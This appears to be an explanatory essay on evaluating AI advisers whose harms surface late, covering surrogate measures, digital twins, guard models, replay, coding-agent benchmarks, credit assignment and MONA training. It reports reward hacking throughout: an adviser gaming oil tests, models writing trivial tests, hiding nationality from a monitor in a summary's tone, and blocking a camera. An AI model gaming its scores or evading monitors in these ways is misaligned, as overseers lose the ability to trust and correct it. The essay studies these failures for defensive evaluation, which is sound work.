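A good surrogate can stop predicting the late outcome once someone rewards an adviser for improving the surrogate. For example, a transformer's oil test result depends on the state of its paper insulation, but also on many other factors, such as when someone last treated the oil. In old records, those other factors vary more or less by accident. An adviser rewarded for a low result has a reason to change them deliberately, which is often easier than protecting the paper.

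Oil regeneration, which cleans old oil for reuse, also removes furfural. An adviser scored on furfural could recommend running the transformer hot on evenings all winter and regenerating the oil every spring. Each recommendation might look reasonable, since clean oil is good for a transformer, but the furfural test would no longer warn of damage to the paper insulation.

Sigerson and colleagues give a similar example from online platforms. A company might find that people who are active seven days after joining an experiment also tend to be active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise but may no longer predict activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. Clicks may predict sales when advertisements are informative, but clickbait can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product.

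### A procedure for choosing the signs

The evaluator should choose the signs before anyone starts using the advice, because the early results will make some of them look more convenient than others.

1. **Map the routes to harm.** List everything the advice changes, and follow each change to the ways it could cause a failure. For the hot evenings, the list would include ageing paper, gas bubbles, worn tap-changer contacts and brittle gaskets. A maintenance engineer should help with the list.

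2. **Choose a sign on each route.** Calculated wear and furfural cover parts of the paper route, and moisture helps with bubbles. If a route has no usable sign, as with clamping force, the evaluator can count exposures such as short-circuit surges, or set a limit on them.

3. **Test the signs on old cases.** Check whether each sign changed before past failures, how long before, and how often it gave a false alarm. Netflix did this before adopting a new measure for its experiments, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes. It compared the old and new measures on 123 past tests, chosen for their similarity to the ones it planned to run. Similarity matters because a sign that works for one kind of change may fail for another. If there are few old failures, the evaluator can test whether first-year measurements predict the paper's condition in year three. Some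 advice still needs long follow-up, because only the late outcome can confirm that the signs were the right ones.

4. **Hold one sign back from the adviser's score.** Developers shouldn't use it to train or adjust the adviser either. If the scored signs improve while this one gets worse, the adviser has probably found a way to improve its score without protecting the transformer.

The held-back sign should not respond to the same tricks as the scored ones. Methanol would be a poor check on an adviser scored on furfural, because regenerating the oil removes both. Muenster and colleagues describe a better candidate, an optical sensor that shines light on the paper through a fibre and estimates the paper's DP from the reflection. Regenerating the oil doesn't remove this evidence, because the sensor reads the paper itself, but it only measures the paper it points at. If developers later adjust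 the adviser until this reading improves too, the evaluator will need to hold back a different sign.

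## Running the consequences forward: simulation, replay and follow-on tasks

Oil tests and other early signs appear only after someone has followed the advice. To judge advice before anyone acts on it, an evaluator needs another source of evidence about its consequences. A computer model can simulate the evenings of ten winters in a few minutes. An evaluator can also present the adviser with old decisions and compare the advice with the known outcomes. In software, the evaluator can also assign a change today that would normally come next year.

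### Carrying the advice forward in a digital twin

A *digital twin* is a running computer model of one particular asset or grid, which its owner keeps correcting with measurements from the real one. The earlier wear calculation covers one evening and starts from temperatures that someone supplies. A twin keeps its state, so each simulated evening starts with the transformer as the previous one left it. To judge the advice about switching the evening load, an evaluator would:

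1. Adjust the twin until it matches the real transformer's load records, temperatures and oil tests.
2. Give the adviser the forecast for a simulated evening and apply whatever it recommends.
3. Calculate the hot spot and the ageing, and deduct the result from the remaining life.
4. Add events that the adviser doesn't control, such as short circuits and heatwaves, about as often as they really happen.
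5. Repeat this for several years and many random sequences of events, then run the same sequences with the power station generating more instead.

This produces two sets of failure dates to compare. It also shows how the adviser responds as demand grows and the equipment ages, which the single-evening calculation can't show.

A digital twin can only show harms that its builders modelled. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a twin of the Greek transmission grid that operators can question in plain English. It calculates voltages and line loadings for a chosen hour, and what would happen if a line dropped out. It models 35 connection points, 46 lines, 245 generators and 20 loads, but no transformers. To set up an hour, it divides the measured total load equally among the 20 loads.

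Those simplifications are reasonable for questions about a single hour. But this twin doesn't model wear, so it would show no damage even if an adviser moved the evening load onto the same substation a thousand times.

### Where a simulation is least reliable

Owners correct a twin with data from ordinary operation, so it can be badly wrong when unusual advice takes the equipment outside that range. Suppose the invented transformer has only ever carried between 50% and 75% of its rated current, in air at 5 °C. Its hot spot settles at 38 °C at the lower load and 59 °C at the higher one. A straight line through those two points fits the whole record and predicts 122 °C at 150%, the load the evaluator wants to know about. The standard equations give 151 °C, and paper ages about 14 times as fast at 151 °C as at 122 °C.

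Engineers have better tools for forecasting transformer temperatures than a straight line. *Data-Driven vs Traditional Approaches to Power Transformer's Top-Oil Temperature Estimation* (2025) describes the standard temperature models as often inaccurate and dependent on the individual transformer. It proposes machine-learning models that give a range for the oil temperature instead of a single figure. *Virtual Temperature Sensors in Power Transformers Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) cites learned models that forecast temperatures better than an IEC benchmark, and others whose training penalises physically impossible answers, which helps when data are scarce. However, researchers can only measure these improvements on recorded loads, and a model that is more accurate than its rivals at 75% load may be less accurate than them at 150%.

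It helps if the model flags predictions that have little data behind them. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) applies a method for doing this to the ageing of transformer insulation. The method separates random variation, which more data won't remove, from uncertainty caused by too little data. If it works well, the second kind should grow when the adviser proposes a load unlike any in the record.

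The twin also has no data from the distant future. Suppose the water that ageing paper releases makes it age three times as fast at the end of its life as at the start, and the twin leaves this effect out. With the hot evenings, the twin predicts a life of 14 years, but the real figure is under eight. After the first year, the twin calculates that 7.1% of the life is used up, when the true figure is 7.7%. No oil test could detect that difference, so a twin can pass every check in its first year and still predict the failure six years too late.

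Updating a digital twin as the real system ages is also an unsolved problem. *Bayesian thermal digital twin for a space habitat* (2026) describes a model that can detect damage from an impact and predict the temperatures that follow. The paper does not resolve how to meet the main requirement for evaluating slow damage, which is to keep the twin reliable over a long period, including by updating it after the real system has degraded.

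Errors in the twin do more harm when an adviser chooses its recommendations by testing them there, because this favors plans whose value the twin overestimates. Suppose 50 plans are equally good, and the twin misjudges each one by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of $100 a day. The plan that scores best will look, on average, about $225 a day better than it is. An evaluator should therefore check the winning plan in a second model, built by different people, that the adviser never used.

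If the owner kept the load records, evaluators can use insulating paper from a scrapped transformer to test both a digital twin and the ageing equation. The hottest weeks in those records are also worth holding back for testing, because they are closest to the conditions the adviser will ask for.

### A guard model trained to look ahead

Engineers have equations for heat in an electrical transformer, but no equations predict what an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by using software tools) will do ten steps from now. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast an agent's actions. The model acts as a guard that watches another agent at work and can stop a step before it happens.

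In one of their examples, an agent has set up a graphics program that depends on the computer's current driver. Later, for an unrelated task, the agent plans to install a newer driver. The installation would succeed but break the graphics program, and a guard that evaluates only the installation would miss this.

At each step, the JANUS guard reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and writes a short forecast of what the agent will probably do next and the consequences. It then uses this forecast to label the course of action safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an "unsafe" label stops the agent. Xiong and colleagues trained the guard on 75,180 examples from simulated tasks, labelled by GPT-5.5. Half of the reward for a forecast depended on how closely it matched what happened next, and half on whether it led to the correct label.

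They tested the guard on four benchmarks. *LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant to delayed harm, has 570 cases in which an early decision can cause trouble later in the task. In some, an attacker is steering the agent. In others, the user is vague. For example, a user asks for theatre seats for "the product leads" on the card they used last time, but has several cards on file. One language model writes the tools' responses, and another judges the whole record of the task.

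The results use the *attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the agent did something unsafe, although many cases have no attacker.

| Guard on LPS-Bench | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-8B, the best other guard model | 0.323 |
| JANUS, trained without forecasting | 0.211 |
| JANUS, trained to forecast but judging without a forecast | 0.163 |
| JANUS in full | 0.075 |
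| JANUS, given a summary of what really came next | 0.053 |

Xiong and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, so the table separates two effects. Training on simulated tasks lowered the rate by 0.112, and forecasting lowered it by a further 0.136. Forecasting therefore seems to matter a good deal, though each figure comes from a single training run.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The training examples include the same kinds of agent error as LPS-Bench, such as overlooking how one task affects another, and a similar process generated them. On AgentLAB, another of the four benchmarks, the rate fell only from 0.123 to 0.088. A guard can also lower this rate by stopping too many actions. Agents with the JANUS guard still completed 68% of the harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the same as with no guard, but Xiong and colleagues report no such check for LPS-Bench.

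The delays in these tests are measured in steps within one task, not years. Even at that scale, the forecasts were poor when the harm was furthest away. When the guard could see only the first quarter of each task, the attack success rate against it on LPS-Bench was 0.498, worse than the 0.332 for Qwen3Guard, a rival. It did better than Qwen3Guard once it could see half. This training would not help a guard predict that a transformer will fail in 2031, because that depends on heat and the transformer's paper insulation, not on the agent's next few actions.

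### Replaying old decisions

In a *replay*, the evaluator gives the adviser a past decision with only the information available at the time, then compares its answer with what happened. A utility with good records could replay several hundred loading decisions from the 2000s in an afternoon. The outcomes reflect every cause of failure, including those a simulation would miss because nobody had thought to model them.

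However, the record shows only how the operators' own choice turned out. Grading only the cases in which the adviser agrees with the operators leaves out any advice that differs from what they did. It is often better for the evaluator to describe what the operators did and ask the adviser to forecast how likely the transformer was to fail within ten years. A good forecast shows that the adviser can foresee the harm, but not that its recommendations take the harm into account.

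Developers can use resolved events for training too. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other news. The model read articles published before a certain date and gave a probability *p* that an event would happen. Once the outcome was known, its reward was

ln(*p*) if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

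A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized. In the long run, the model scores highest by giving the probability its evidence best supports.

Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Before training, the model scored 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to every question. Training reduced its score to 0.179. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Training also reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, from 0.22 to 0.10.

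This is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes alone, but the events resolved within days or weeks. The model also couldn't influence them, so each question had one true answer whatever the model said. Advice is different because following it changes the outcome.

### When the adviser has already seen the outcome

An adviser asked today whether a heart patient in 1987 should take encainide will probably say no, because its training data includes accounts of the CAST trial. This correct answer doesn't show that the adviser would have foreseen the deaths, or that it would notice the same problem in a new drug. This is *leakage*, in which knowledge of the outcome gets into a test that is supposed to exclude it.

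Turtel and colleagues took several precautions:

- They used only events that resolved after the end of the model's training data.
- They gave the model only articles published by the date of the forecast, and dropped any whose date was missing or unclear.
- A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcomes.
- The training forecasts ended in January 2025 and the test forecasts began in February.

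These precautions depend on accurate dates. The developer has to know when the training data actually ended, and an article may keep its original date even after an editor updates it.

A more basic difficulty is that long delays give the adviser hindsight. Suppose an adviser's training data end in January 2026, and a transformer that operators began overloading in 2016 fails that June. The data can't include the failure, but they do cover the ten years of overloading before it, with new loading guides, changes in practice and perhaps reports of failures in similar units. The adviser is answering a question from 2016 with the knowledge of 2026, so a good result overstates how well it would judge a new kind of advice today.

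A utility's unpublished maintenance records are the best protection against an adviser recalling the outcome, since they are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. For public cases, the evaluator can first give the adviser just the names and dates and ask what happened. If it reports the outcome correctly, the case is useless for replay. The evaluator can also compare the adviser's forecasts for outcomes before and after the end of its training data. If the later forecasts are much worse on questions of similar difficulty, some of the earlier success probably came from memory.

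Removing one kind of contamination can make another worse. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to have agents redo past software changes and see whether *technical debt*, the extra future work that a quick solution creates, builds up faster than it did with the human versions. The study, which has no results yet, will use only changes from before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human side of the comparison, and will hide each project's later history from the agents. But a model has probably seen old public code in training, so an agent might reproduce the human solution from memory and make the two sides look more alike than they are.

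### Assigning next year's work today

Late harm in software often comes from code that works now but is hard to change later. An evaluator can test for this by having another agent attempt a later change as soon as the first code is written.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in all. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage the agent starts a new session with only its earlier code and the new requirements. It never sees the tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly.

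None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of the stages. That figure is low partly because tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can cause failures in all later stages. When only each stage's new tests were counted, the best result was 28.1%.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. A function's *cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through it, which grows with each "if" and each loop. They gave each function a weight:

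weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

*Erosion*, the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10, rose in 77% of the runs. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The agents' code was on average twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-run Python projects. Agents instructed to avoid these habits started with cleaner code, but it mostly still deteriorated as they worked, and they passed slightly fewer stages.

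The comparison with human projects is loose because no human programmers attempted the same 36 problems. Erosion and verbosity are also surrogate measures, which matter here only if eroded or verbose code is harder to change. The benchmark can't test that because it never gives an agent a cleaner version of the same program to extend.

### Hidden costs or inherited failures?

Two other studies did give agents alternative versions of the starting code. In each, an agent attempts a later task twice, once from code that people wrote and once from code that an agent wrote. The agent, task and tests stay the same, so a consistent difference in results should come from the starting code.

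| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, in ten programming languages | 100 sequences of three changes, from 50 Python projects |
| Agent's earlier work | Rewriting functions that the researchers had emptied | Making the one or two preceding changes |
| Did that work have to pass its tests? | Yes | No |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

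Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can pass its tests and still be harder for agents to work on than human-written code. Agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, more in three and the same share in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% of tasks solved on human-written code to 32.0% on agent-written code. The largest gain was 6.2 points, but that comparison had only 16 tasks.

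To find out why, they examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded from one version and failed from the other. The complexity and length of the earlier code didn't predict which version would lead to success. Whether the first agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors predicted the result better. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version fills in a blank and carries on. With such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. These changes resemble the relay with the raised threshold, since nothing goes wrong until a later task depends on the old behaviour. They are far from a full explanation, though, because a language model used as a judge could trace the failed test to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

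Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found that agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of 1,996 paired tasks when they built on their own earlier changes. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, success fell 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. But in 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier code was already failing some of those tests when the new task began. In these pairs, agents almost never repaired the inherited failures, and they also did 7.6 points worse on the new task itself.

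The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, which left 619 pairs. In these, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

The two results conflict on whether passing the tests is enough, perhaps partly because their material differed. The 619 pairs were relatively easy, because an agent had already succeeded at the earlier work. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded in 54% of them, compared with 24% of the pairs with inherited failures. Pan and colleagues' projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, whereas the biggest drop in the other study came in a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Code that passes its tests could be a sound basis for small jobs and still cause trouble in large ones.

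The studies' results also depend on how much the tests cover. If someone had written a test for the missing value, the changed error handling would have counted as an inherited failure instead of a hidden problem. Both results support running the old tests after every change and adding tests for bad inputs and errors, where Patel and colleagues found the clearest differences.

Neither study gives much evidence that erosion is a useful warning sign. Pan and colleagues found that simpler earlier changes sometimes helped with the next task, but no property they measured predicted when an agent's code would hinder the next task. But their sequences had only three changes, and badly organised code may take longer than that to cause trouble.

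Leakage could also affect both comparisons. The human versions come from public projects, so they may be in a model's training data, together with the change that came next. An agent that has memorized the real solution can apply it directly to the human code but has to adapt it to the agent's version. Some of the measured disadvantage of the agent's version could therefore come from the model's familiarity with the human code.

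Follow-on tasks also need to resemble the work that will actually follow. In both studies agents did the later work, but *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make 87.7% of the later changes to agent-written code. Counting only the changes made by agents can give a different impression. Devin was the only agent that followed up its own code within 30 days, but agents made only about a quarter of all the follow-up changes.

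Records from real projects are mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that lines of agent-written code receive corrections at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines, although agent-written code does not uniformly need more maintenance. The higher correction rate is consistent with hidden faults, but reviewers may also look harder at code they know an agent wrote.

### Matching the method to the harm

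| Method | What it suits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Wear that follows known physics | It leaves out the harm, or the advice goes beyond the data |
| Trained forecaster | Side effects a few steps ahead in a task | The harm is far off or unlike the training examples |
| Replay | Common decisions with good private records | The outcome has leaked, or nobody has tried the advice before |
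| Follow-on tasks | Damage to work that someone can do early | The tasks are too few or too easy, or others will do the real work |

The paired design from software would also work on a grid. An evaluator could run two copies of a twin through the same three winters, one following the adviser and the other paying the power station, and then give both copies the same new problems. A short circuit on a nearby line would expose a relay whose threshold the adviser had raised, and the failure of a neighbouring transformer would expose the sale of the spare, both of which a calculation of insulation life would miss. The utility's own incident records are a good source of these problems because they include combinations of events that a designer might not think of.

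Before relying on the result, the evaluator should run the same comparison on a recommendation that engineers already know to be harmful. If both copies perform equally well, the twin is missing something that matters, and a favorable result for the adviser provides very little evidence that its advice is safe.

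## Assigning credit to early advice and giving feedback before the outcome is known

Over ten winters, the adviser in the substation makes about 1,200 recommendations to run one transformer hot, and the transformer fails once. A developer who wants to improve the adviser needs to know how much each recommendation contributed to the failure, a problem called *credit assignment*. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and define it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a limited amount of experience. Credit assignment relies on many cases, unlike an investigation into why one transformer failed.

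Delay makes credit assignment hard because many other decisions come between the advice and the result. Most of them have little effect individually, since one hot evening uses only about 0.01% of the insulation's life. Different histories can also lead to the same state, which Pignatelli and colleagues call *transpositions*, a term from chess. Insulating paper made brittle by a thousand hot evenings looks much like paper made brittle by fifty years of ordinary service. Most of the transformers also haven't failed yet, so there are few outcomes to learn from.

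### How far back a final result can reach

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) derives a limit on how many stages back a final result can be informative. It models a production line where each item passes through many stages, the factory tests it only at the end, and an engineer wants to know whether a particular stage is working.

A working stage and a faulty one send out different mixes of items. Emadi measures the difference between the mixes as

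Δ² = Σ (*p* − *q*)² / *q*

where *p* is the share of items in a given condition if the stage works, *q* is the share if it is faulty, and the sum covers every condition. If a working stage sends out 90% sound items and a faulty one 70%, with the rest marginal, Δ² is about 0.19.

Each later stage can shrink this difference. Polishing, for example, may repair some marginal items and spoil a few sound ones, which brings the two mixes closer together. The largest fraction of the difference that can survive one stage is η. If every stage has a 4% chance of turning a sound item marginal and the same chance of the reverse, η is about 0.85. After *k* later stages, at most η^*k* × Δ² remains, so the engineer needs about 1/(η^*k* × Δ²) finished items to detect it.

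Let *n* be the number of independent finished items whose test results the engineer has. Solving for *k* gives the *critical horizon*, the largest number of stages back that the results could possibly reach:

critical horizon ≈ ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a 50-stage process for making computer chips, with 10,000 finished wafers and Δ² = 0.2, so *n*Δ² is 2,000 and its natural logarithm is 7.60.

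| η | ln(1/η) | Critical horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.163 | 47 stages |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 72 stages |

With η at 0.85, the final tests can't reach the first few stages. With η at 0.90, Emadi concludes that they are enough for the whole line. That is slightly stronger than the theorem, which proves that nobody can judge a stage beyond the horizon but doesn't guarantee that anybody can judge every stage within it. (The short formula also leaves out a small correction for the error rate the engineer will accept. With a total error rate of 10%, the 47 becomes 48.)

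More data helps little. With η at 0.85, doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by about four stages, and reaching back 100 stages would take about 57 million wafers. Running many continuations from the same starting point doesn't help much either, because their results tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, Emadi calculates that 500 continuations provide about as much information as five independent ones. An evaluator who runs a simulated transformer forward 500 times from one starting point could have the same problem if an error in that starting point affects every run.

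### Where to put the checkpoints

With an intermediate inspection, the engineer only has to trace a stage's effect as far as the next inspection. Emadi proves that if every stage blurs the difference equally, spacing the inspections evenly is best for the stage that is hardest to judge. For a process of *H* stages, the minimum number of inspections is *H* divided by the critical horizon, rounded up, minus one. The 50-stage line with a horizon of 48 therefore needs one inspection, at stage 25.

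That inspection can save more money than it costs. In Emadi's example, a final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection adds $50. By the same formulas, judging the earliest stage from final tests alone takes at least 13,700 wafers, which cost $137,000 to test. Adding an inspection halfway through lowers the minimum to about 236 wafers, which cost about $14,000 to inspect and test.

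When some stages blur the difference more than others, the engineer can add up ln(1/η) across the stages. The limit for this sum is the logarithm of *n*Δ², with the small correction for error, and each inspection should come as late as possible without exceeding it. Emadi applies this to 50 contacts between a company and a customer. Only 60% of the difference survives each of the first 11 contacts, but 95% survives each later one. With 1,000 customers and Δ² = 0.3, the limit is 5.91. The first 11 contacts add up to 5.62, so the inspection comes at contact 16. The remaining 34 add up to only 1.74 and need no further inspection.

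For a transformer, this suggests testing before anything that will disturb the evidence, as well as at regular intervals. Regenerating the oil removes furfural, so an oil sample taken the day before is far more useful than one taken the day after.

### Wear accumulates instead of fading

Emadi's result requires η to be below 1, but for worn insulation η may be very close to 1. If one transformer has 19 more equivalent hours of wear than another, and both then go through the same thousand evenings, the gap is still 19 hours. Emadi notes that nothing fades in a process where each state leads to its own distinct successor. In that case η is 1, so ln(1/η) is zero and the horizon is infinite.

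The effect of a single evening can still be hard to detect because wear on other evenings varies. Suppose an evaluator can measure total wear exactly, but wear on each of the other evenings varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 equivalent hours. After 1,200 evenings, the standard deviation of total wear is 10 × √1200, or about 346 hours. Detecting one extra hot evening that adds 19 hours then takes roughly (346/19)², or about 330 transformers. The number of transformers needed grows in proportion to the number of evenings. With η at 0.85, it would have more than 80 digits.

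The adviser makes the same recommendation every time, so the evaluator rarely needs to judge a single evening. The useful comparison is between following the routine for ten winters and not following it. The difference is 1,200 × 19, or 22,800 hours, which is 66 times the random variation.

Owners see failures but not totals, and failures also depend on chance events such as short circuits. Each case is therefore less informative, but Emadi shows that a noisy final test reduces the information only once, rather than at every stage. For wear, then, the main difficulties are the wait for failures to appear and the small number of them.

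The effect of early advice does fade when something makes cases with different histories more alike. If owners reduce the load after a bad oil test, for example, the failure rate of the damaged units moves closer to that of the healthy ones. If an engineer resets every relay at an annual review, a relay that had a dangerous threshold for eleven months looks the same afterwards as one that never did. The final record is then little help in judging the advice, and only a check made before the reset would catch the dangerous threshold.

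### Recovering single steps from a total

*Outcome supervision* is feedback based only on the final result. *Process supervision* is feedback on each step, given before the final result is known. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that under certain conditions, learning from either takes a similar amount of data, even though process supervision might be expected to teach an adviser faster.

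Suppose one transformer went through 100 hot evenings and 20 mild ones and accumulated 1,960 equivalent hours of wear, while another went through 40 hot and 80 mild and accumulated 1,000. Solving the two equations gives 19 hours for a hot evening and 3 for a mild one, although nobody measured the wear from any single evening. With many cases and some noise, an analyst would fit the step values by least squares, which is how Jia and colleagues estimate a score for every step from data that contain only totals.

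Their guarantee has three main conditions. The total must be the sum of the step scores. The analyst's set of candidate scoring rules must include the true one. The records must also cover the situations and actions that the new adviser would produce. For example, if no transformer in the records ran at 150% of its rating, the totals contain no information about the effects of doing so. When these conditions hold, their bound on the number of cases needed grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by eight. This polynomial growth is much slower than Emadi's exponential growth.

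Emadi explains that the two results don't conflict because Jia and colleagues assume a bounded gap between the records and what a new adviser would do. In a long process where every step can go wrong, that gap can itself grow exponentially with the number of steps. The two papers also model the outcome differently. In Jia and colleagues' model, every step adds its own term to the total, so later steps don't erase an early step's contribution. In Emadi's, the result depends only on the item's final condition, so an early step matters only if its effect lasts through every later stage. Insulation wear is closer to Jia and colleagues' model, while a fault that later work may repair or hide is closer to Emadi's.

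When the conditions fail, even a short process can be hard to learn from final results alone, especially if the step scores combine in a complicated way. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe a two-step problem in which the learner already knows how each action changes the situation and has to discover only the rewards. If the rewards depend on *d* features, the number of trials needed to learn from final results grows exponentially with *d*. With a score after each step, it grows only with *d*².

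### Learning from the next estimate

A developer doesn't have to wait for the final result to correct an early prediction. In *temporal-difference learning*, the developer corrects it towards the next prediction instead, which draws on newer information. The rule is

new *V*(now) = *V*(now) + α × [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)]

*V* is the prediction for a given state, *r* is any result that arrives during the step, γ is the weight on the future, and α sets the size of the correction.

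In this example, identical transformers all follow the hot-evening routine and fail at the end of their third winter. *V* is the predicted chance of failure at the start of each winter, and its correct value is always 1. α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The result *r* is 0 until the failure, when it is 1 and the sequence ends.

| Predictions | First winter | Second winter | Third winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
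| After one failure | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two failures | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three failures | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

After the second failure, for example, the second-winter prediction rises from 0 to 0.25, halfway to the third-winter prediction of 0.5. The warning moves back one winter with each failure, so the first-winter prediction doesn't change until the third failure. But when a fourth transformer reaches its second winter, the first-winter prediction immediately rises from 0.125 to 0.3125, more than a year before that transformer fails. Once the later predictions are partly accurate, the earlier ones can improve without waiting for more failures.

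This works only if the developer describes the state well enough. If the description includes the load and the oil temperature but not the condition of the paper insulation, a worn transformer and a sound one get the same prediction. The developer also needs some finished cases, because without them each prediction only moves towards another guess. An error in the third-winter prediction will spread to the second and then to the first.

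Emadi describes experiments in which networks trained on the final results of long chains of reasoning gave nearly the same prediction for every early step. Emadi argues that this was the best available prediction, because the results contained almost no information about those steps.

### Scoring each step as it happens

Process supervision scores each step, so it avoids the wait for the outcome if someone can recognise a bad step. In mathematics, a marker can check each line of a proof. In the substation, the overseer can use the wear calculation to score each evening's recommendation the next morning. This requires a reliable standard for a good step before the outcome is known, and that standard usually comes from older outcomes, such as the laboratory tests behind the ageing equation. If a step causes a harm that nobody has connected with it, the step can still get a perfect score.

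The overseer also has to combine the step scores correctly. Adding them up suits wear, because the damage adds up, but not work in which one mistake ruins the whole result. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the expected score is 99 out of 100, but the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. Emadi examined 50 chains of reasoning by a language model on school mathematics problems. In 16% of them, at least four-fifths of the steps were correct but the final answer was wrong. Resetting a relay, selling a spare and postponing an inspection may each look like a minor fault in a long and otherwise sensible record.

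Training an adviser to maximise the sum of its step scores creates a further problem. The adviser can learn to accept a lower score now to get higher ones later, including by interfering with how the overseer scores it. For example, it could advise running the transformer hot all winter and then regenerating the oil to get a clean test. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want.

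### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the largest

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

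Under MONA, it favours the action with the largest

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The adviser still learns to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In the oil example, a clean test in spring no longer adds to the reward for a hot evening in January.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, with the same step scores for both, in three settings:

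- **Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.
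- **Reviewing loans.** The model had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the nationality had no such effect on the decisions.
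- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid game, the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in for a double reward. MONA agents pushed in one box.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the published data for a neural-network version of the box game to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking, while MONA ended with none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

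Those MONA agents had an overseer with perfect foresight. In other runs, Heath replaced it with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a real developer would have. The best of these runs again showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have improved the result. It might also have revealed reward hacking, because an agent that failed most of its attempts had no chance to learn it.

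MONA's main advantage over monitoring is that the overseer doesn't have to notice the trick. But the overseer has the demanding job of foreseeing which actions will be useful. In the box game, MONA still worked when this foresight was moderately wrong, as long as the agent could plan a few steps ahead, although planning further ahead also made hacking more likely.

For late harm, a more basic limitation is that the overseer may not recognise the harm. In most of the transformer examples, the adviser recommends a hot evening because hot evenings are cheap, not as part of a plan to fool anyone, and an overseer who doesn't know about insulation ageing will approve each one. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. Larger steps can make this worse, because an overseer asked to approve a whole winter's schedule at once may miss what would be obvious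 in one evening's plan.

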